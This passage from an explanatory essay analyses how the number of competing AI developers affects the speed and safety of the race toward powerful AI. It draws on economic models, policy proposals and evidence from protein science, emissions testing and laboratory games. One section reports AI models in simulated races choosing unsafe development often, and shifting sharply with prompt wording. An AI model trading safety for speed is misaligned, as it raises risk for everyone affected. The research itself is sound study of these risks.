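Gan presents this as an ideal case. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it waits, and one that keeps some research private still has something to race for. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If just having a powerful model is dangerous, publishing how to build one would enable more groups to cause a disaster. Publishing how capable a model is, without explaining how to build it, avoids that problem and can still help sustain pacing.

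On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

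In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers devote more compute to safety. If every developer raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if developers didn't respond by raising their research from 50% to 75%. With 25% of compute devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

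Gan's developers choose their research shares once, without watching each other, so his result leaves out how outside auditors under the accord might affect speed by revealing hidden progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, visible progress helps developers sustain pacing. But rivals can respond only to progress they know about, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

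### Mergers and limits on entry

If large groups struggle to slow down, governments could try to make the group smaller by allowing mergers or keeping new developers out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* concludes that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda told UChicago News that the answer may be to combine policies that first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because, in the paper's model, extra resources make AGI safer only when there are few firms.

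A single merger might change little. In Gan's main example, going from five developers to four has no effect, and only the reductions from three to two and from two to one bring large improvements. The market experiments also show the clearest restraint with only two firms. But *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, which Polborn wrote alone in 2025, uses a different model from the one with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In that earlier model, two is the most dangerous number of developers, so a merger that leaves two could increase the danger.

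Gan's figures also assume that each remaining developer has the same compute as before, but a real merger would pool it. If two developers merged and kept spending half their compute on research, the combined developer would finish in about 14 months instead of 18, under Gan's assumptions about compute. It would have to cut its research share to 25% to keep the old pace. A merger therefore slows the race only if weaker competition slows research more than the pooled compute speeds it up.

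Having fewer developers could also create a leader so far ahead that it won't slow down. In the pacing example, the leader slowed down only if it earned less than about 2.4 times as much as its rival. Two evenly matched developers are more likely to slow down together than two developers with one far ahead.

Limits on entry benefit existing developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A pause can preserve such a lead. In the contest for customers with γ = 1, a developer one level ahead has 73% of the market and would keep that share for as long as neither developer advanced.

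Bueno de Mesquita gives UChicago News a less cynical reason for companies to support regulation, which is that common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Both motives could apply, and the design of the rule a company supports can help to tell them apart. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits while its rival catches up. A leader that supported such a rule would be giving up the advantage it would keep if all developers froze where they were.

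Adding a developer could even make the race safer if the newcomer were cautious enough. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety before speed could reduce the danger by encouraging private firms to be more careful, whereas an ordinary new firm would increase it.

### One national project

A government could go further and combine all its country's frontier research into a single project. This would end the domestic race and leave fewer powerful models to guard. If no other country were racing, Gan's single-developer case suggests a 6% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

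However, other countries are also racing. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the United States and China each had only one project, that would leave two developers, for which Gan's corresponding figure is 53%. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

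Two national projects might find it easier to negotiate an agreement than a dozen companies would. The experiments with pairs of firms give some support for this, although states have military reasons to distrust each other that firms in a laboratory don't. A state can also require its companies to follow a common rule without merging them, so it could negotiate as one party while still having several developers.

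A single project would put more weight on one organisation's judgment. It would remove the danger that the most optimistic of several developers goes ahead when the others would not, but nobody outside the project would be able to notice its mistakes. OpenAI disclosed a break-in, which led Anthropic to search its own records and find three more. A lone developer would get no such warnings, and a flaw in its methods would affect every frontier model in the country.

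A national project would also concentrate power. Whoever ran it would control the country's most powerful technology, and customers and employees would have no domestic competitor to turn to. Altman supports pacing but has warned against leaving control of AI with a few entities, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The race models measure disaster and profit but not concentration of power, so a single developer looks safer in them than it would to someone who also feared misuse by its owner.

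Competing developers could instead agree to limit the speed of research, but antitrust law may stand in the way. In the experiments, pairs of firms learned the kind of restraint that competition authorities call collusion. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on pacing, and Constantin reports that Europe has no equivalent. Gan notes that even the regular meetings to set safety standards that the White House accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns.

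US law already allows some cooperation between competitors. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, by which qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are judged on their overall effects instead of being banned outright. He argues for treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Developers that agreed on safety or pace could still compete for customers with their existing technology, unlike developers that merged. But Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption for these agreements would be harmless to consumers.

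## What does evidence from experiments and other fields show about rivals and caution?

In structural biology, scientists who expect a rival work faster and tend to produce worse results. When garages that test vehicle emissions have more competitors nearby, they pass more cars that should fail. Both findings support the models in which rivalry makes developers faster or less careful. Evidence on races with a shared disaster is thinner, because the experiments so far either keep the number of players fixed or change the rewards at the same time as the number of players.

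### Races to publish in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality doesn't depend on opinion. The main sample contains 20,434 structures of previously unsolved proteins.

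A protein structure counts as contested if separate teams were working on it at about the same time. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were contested. The measure is yes or no, so it can't show whether a fifth team adds to the effect of a second.

Teams in a contested race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein think this comparison understates the effect on quality, because scientists respond to rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals turn up. They therefore also compare proteins by importance, measured by the number of citations predicted from facts known beforehand. Important proteins are more likely to be contested.

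| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contested against uncontested proteins | 5 months less | Almost the same |
| Important against less important proteins | 2.5 months less (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same gap, beyond that found in groups less concerned with being first | Over 4 months less (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein used publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups aim to cover many different proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Their structures were also worse for more important proteins, but the drop in quality was smaller. If extra difficulty affects everyone equally, competition explains the remaining drop of 0.4 standard deviations.

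A survey experiment gives more direct evidence. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told a rival team was probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, lowering an index of care by 3.4%. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. But the projects were imaginary, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists contacted completed the survey.

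Scientists in the survey also put the chance of having a competitor at 57% for an ordinary project and 72% for one likely to reach a top journal. In the archive, roughly 6% to 10% of proteins were contested, though the survey and archive figures aren't directly comparable because the archive misses teams that gave up. But if fear of unseen rivals is enough to make people hurry, the number of active developers may be a poor measure of the pressure each one feels.

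Later work closed most of the quality gap attributed to racing. The gap shrank by about 75% when Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version anyone later deposited. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a completely new experiment. They estimated that this repeat work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. A shared disaster would leave nobody to make such improvements, so the same loss of care would matter far more.

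Structural biologists once avoided rushing by custom. When a team had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to solve the structure. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Because both changes happened together, the effect of the number of teams can't be isolated, but the history fits the market experiments in which larger groups of firms failed to hold back.

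### Counting competitors in emissions testing

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, counted rivals directly. They examined 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities in New York State, most of them garages and car dealers. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail and then earn money from those customers' repairs for years.

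Each additional testing facility within 0.2 miles is associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 after controlling for neighbourhood and the cars' age, mileage and model. Only 7% of cars fail, so one more competitor means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead. The first competitor has about three times the average effect. The estimated pass rate keeps rising up to the sixth competitor, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that each has the same effect.

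Crowded neighbourhoods could differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should matter less:

- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other facilities were nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely than other owners to switch garages when there are competitors nearby, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.
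- Cars built from 2001 onwards face a test that is harder to manipulate. Competition had almost no effect on them, whereas each competitor added about 0.25 points to the pass rate of older cars.

These comparisons make it likely that garages were cheating to keep customers. They also support the idea that, in a contest for customers, a rival changes a developer's behaviour only if customers respond to what the rival offers.

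New garages reacted about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones. With no competitors, new garages were stricter than established ones. Polborn's case for having more developers assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing firms. That assumption fails in the parts of this market with the most competition.

The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to technology races. First, Bennett and colleagues only inferred the cheating from pass rates. Second, pollution harms the public, while a lenient garage loses almost nothing unless inspectors catch it. A developer in a race with a shared disaster also puts its own business at risk, which should make it more careful than a garage.

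Bennett and colleagues also describe two studies of competition in other fields. Becker and Milbourn found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Snyder found that competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. The exaggerations largely cancelled out, and patients fared about as well as if every centre had been honest. In a race with a fully additive hazard, by contrast, each developer's carelessness would add to the total risk.

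### Contests in the laboratory

In laboratory contests, researchers can change the number of rivals without changing the prize. In a Tullock contest, participants spend money to compete for a prize, and each participant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Standard theory predicts that each of N participants will spend (N − 1)/N² of the prize, which is 25% with two participants, 22% with three and 16% with five. The same factor appeared in Polborn's model, where it made each developer more careful as the number of developers grew.

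People usually spend more than this. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied the size of the group between sessions. Models that allow for imperfect reasoning fitted the results well, and the best fit required less rational behaviour in larger groups. This casts some doubt on Polborn's prediction, which depends on developers recognising how little a small lead is worth in a large field. But participants risked only their own money, so the results don't show whether they would be equally reckless when the danger was to everyone.

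In other contest experiments, players in two-person contests spent less when they faced the same opponent repeatedly than when their opponents kept changing. In three-person contests, keeping the same opponents made no difference to spending. As in the market experiments, two players seem to learn restraint more easily than a larger group.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them to play companies in a race, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front when it ended won a prize of 100, or the two split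 it if they were level.

A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything. For a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and it was proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often. The researchers had expected players to be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

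The rules help to explain why such a high maximum risk had so little effect. If two players made only safe choices in a nine-round race, each would finish with 59, including half the prize. If one of them had made a single unsafe choice, that player would have won the whole prize and finished with 110, with only a 10% risk of losing it in the most dangerous version. A single unsafe choice was therefore worth the risk, although choosing unsafely in every round was not.

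Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that, for a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was weaker and depended on how the analysis treated their first move. In a larger field, a developer would see more rivals taking risks, and more developers would be behind the leader. Both could make the race more dangerous, but the experiment doesn't test this because every race had two players.

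The disaster also harmed only the winner, and the other player kept their earnings from the rounds. Players therefore had no reason to fear their opponent's carelessness and could not protect anyone else by stopping.

### AI models in races and shared disasters

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used the same kind of race to test AI models and extended it to as many as five players. In 180 races among copies of the same model, two of OpenAI's smaller models chose unsafe development this often:

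| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe choices don't rise steadily with the number of players for either model. Pham and colleagues caution against attributing these differences to group size alone, because adding players also changed the rewards and lengthened the instructions. If everyone played safe, each player earned 0.33 a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 a round in a group of five.

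The wording of the instructions affected the models' choices far more than the number of players did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano. The models may also have misunderstood the race. Another audited model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence about how companies would respond to another competitor.

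The game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does include a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's remaining savings. If every player pays a fair share of 20 units, each is certain to keep 20, whereas if nobody pays, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens. Meeting the target is therefore better for the group only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%.

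Four of the five AI models tested paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, which wasted money. Several could identify the better choice when asked but kept paying the same amount. When the models were told that only their own payoff mattered, one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, began to pay little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with people, groups reached the target mainly when the risk was high.

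In mixed groups, one model that stopped paying in the last round could make the group miss the target if the other players had paid exactly their fair shares. Such a model resembles a single developer that refuses to stop, except that a group in this game could protect itself by paying extra in advance.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if players copied whichever model earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least spread, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did better at moderate and high risk. A race that threatens everyone is closer to the population of six, because there is no other group whose success the developers could copy. Every game had six players, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller group would have avoided the catastrophe more often.

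### Rivalry and the pace of AI development

The number of AI developers near the frontier depends on how large a gap still counts as near. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests a small group, probably close to the four big labs that endorsed slower development in September 2026. If a gap of 6 to 12 months still counts, the group also includes Chinese developers. The cutoff matters less in Gan's main example, where a fifth developer changes nothing, than in emissions testing, where the fifth competitor still seemed to have an effect.

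Faster development would not by itself show that competition had become stronger. In Gan's model, growth in computing power would double the pace of progress after a year even if no developer entered and none changed the share of compute it used for research. In his main example, going from two developers to three raises that share from 11% to 50%. About 13 months of growth in compute would give each developer the same increase in research. Someone who simply compared release dates before and after a rival's entry could easily mistake one cause for the other.

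Shorter testing before a release would be just as hard to interpret. A company might cut tests to keep up with its rivals, or its tools might do the same work faster. Anthropic needed only two days to find its three break-ins, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which tests a company had planned, which it dropped and which known problems remained at release.

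Researchers could isolate the effect of rivalry by looking at what a company does just after a competitor unexpectedly releases a model. The company's money, computers and testing tools would be nearly the same as a week earlier, so a sudden cut in planned tests would point to competition. Researchers could also compare specialised products in markets where customers switch at different speeds, as Bennett and colleagues did with luxury and ordinary cars. On OpenRouter, a programming model loses customers much faster than a translation model. The comparison would be harder with a general model that serves both markets.

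Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer with close rivals can still slow down somewhat. But it is a single decision, and there is no comparable decision by a developer without rivals.

### Speed, care and the final stop

Structural biologists hurry when they fear a rival, as developers do in Gan's model. Garages become more lenient with each added competitor, and the first probably matters most. Gan's model and the contest for customers show the same pattern. Neither finding supports Polborn's prediction that developers become more careful when a third or fourth joins, although garages, unlike his developers, don't share the harm they cause.

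The size of these effects is a poor guide to a technology race. Scientists racing to publish compete for a prize but face no shared disaster, and garages ignore a harm that falls on other people. In a technology race, competition for the prize and neglect of the shared danger strengthen each other, as they do in Gan's model.

None of these studies tests when developers would stop for good. Structural biologists stop by publishing, which is how a team wins, whereas a developer that stops first usually falls behind. In the AI-race games, the race ends at a random time, and players can only choose how to run it.

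A direct experiment would let players leave permanently, tell the others whenever someone leaves, and vary the number of players while keeping the rewards comparable. It could test the prediction from the contest for customers that two players should stop together if the danger depends only on the frontier, but that one should leave well before the other if each adds its own danger.

Such an experiment could show how people respond to a crowded hazard, but not how large that hazard is relative to the solo hazard, because the experimenter would set both. For AI, evidence on their relative size has to come from records of real accidents and near misses.
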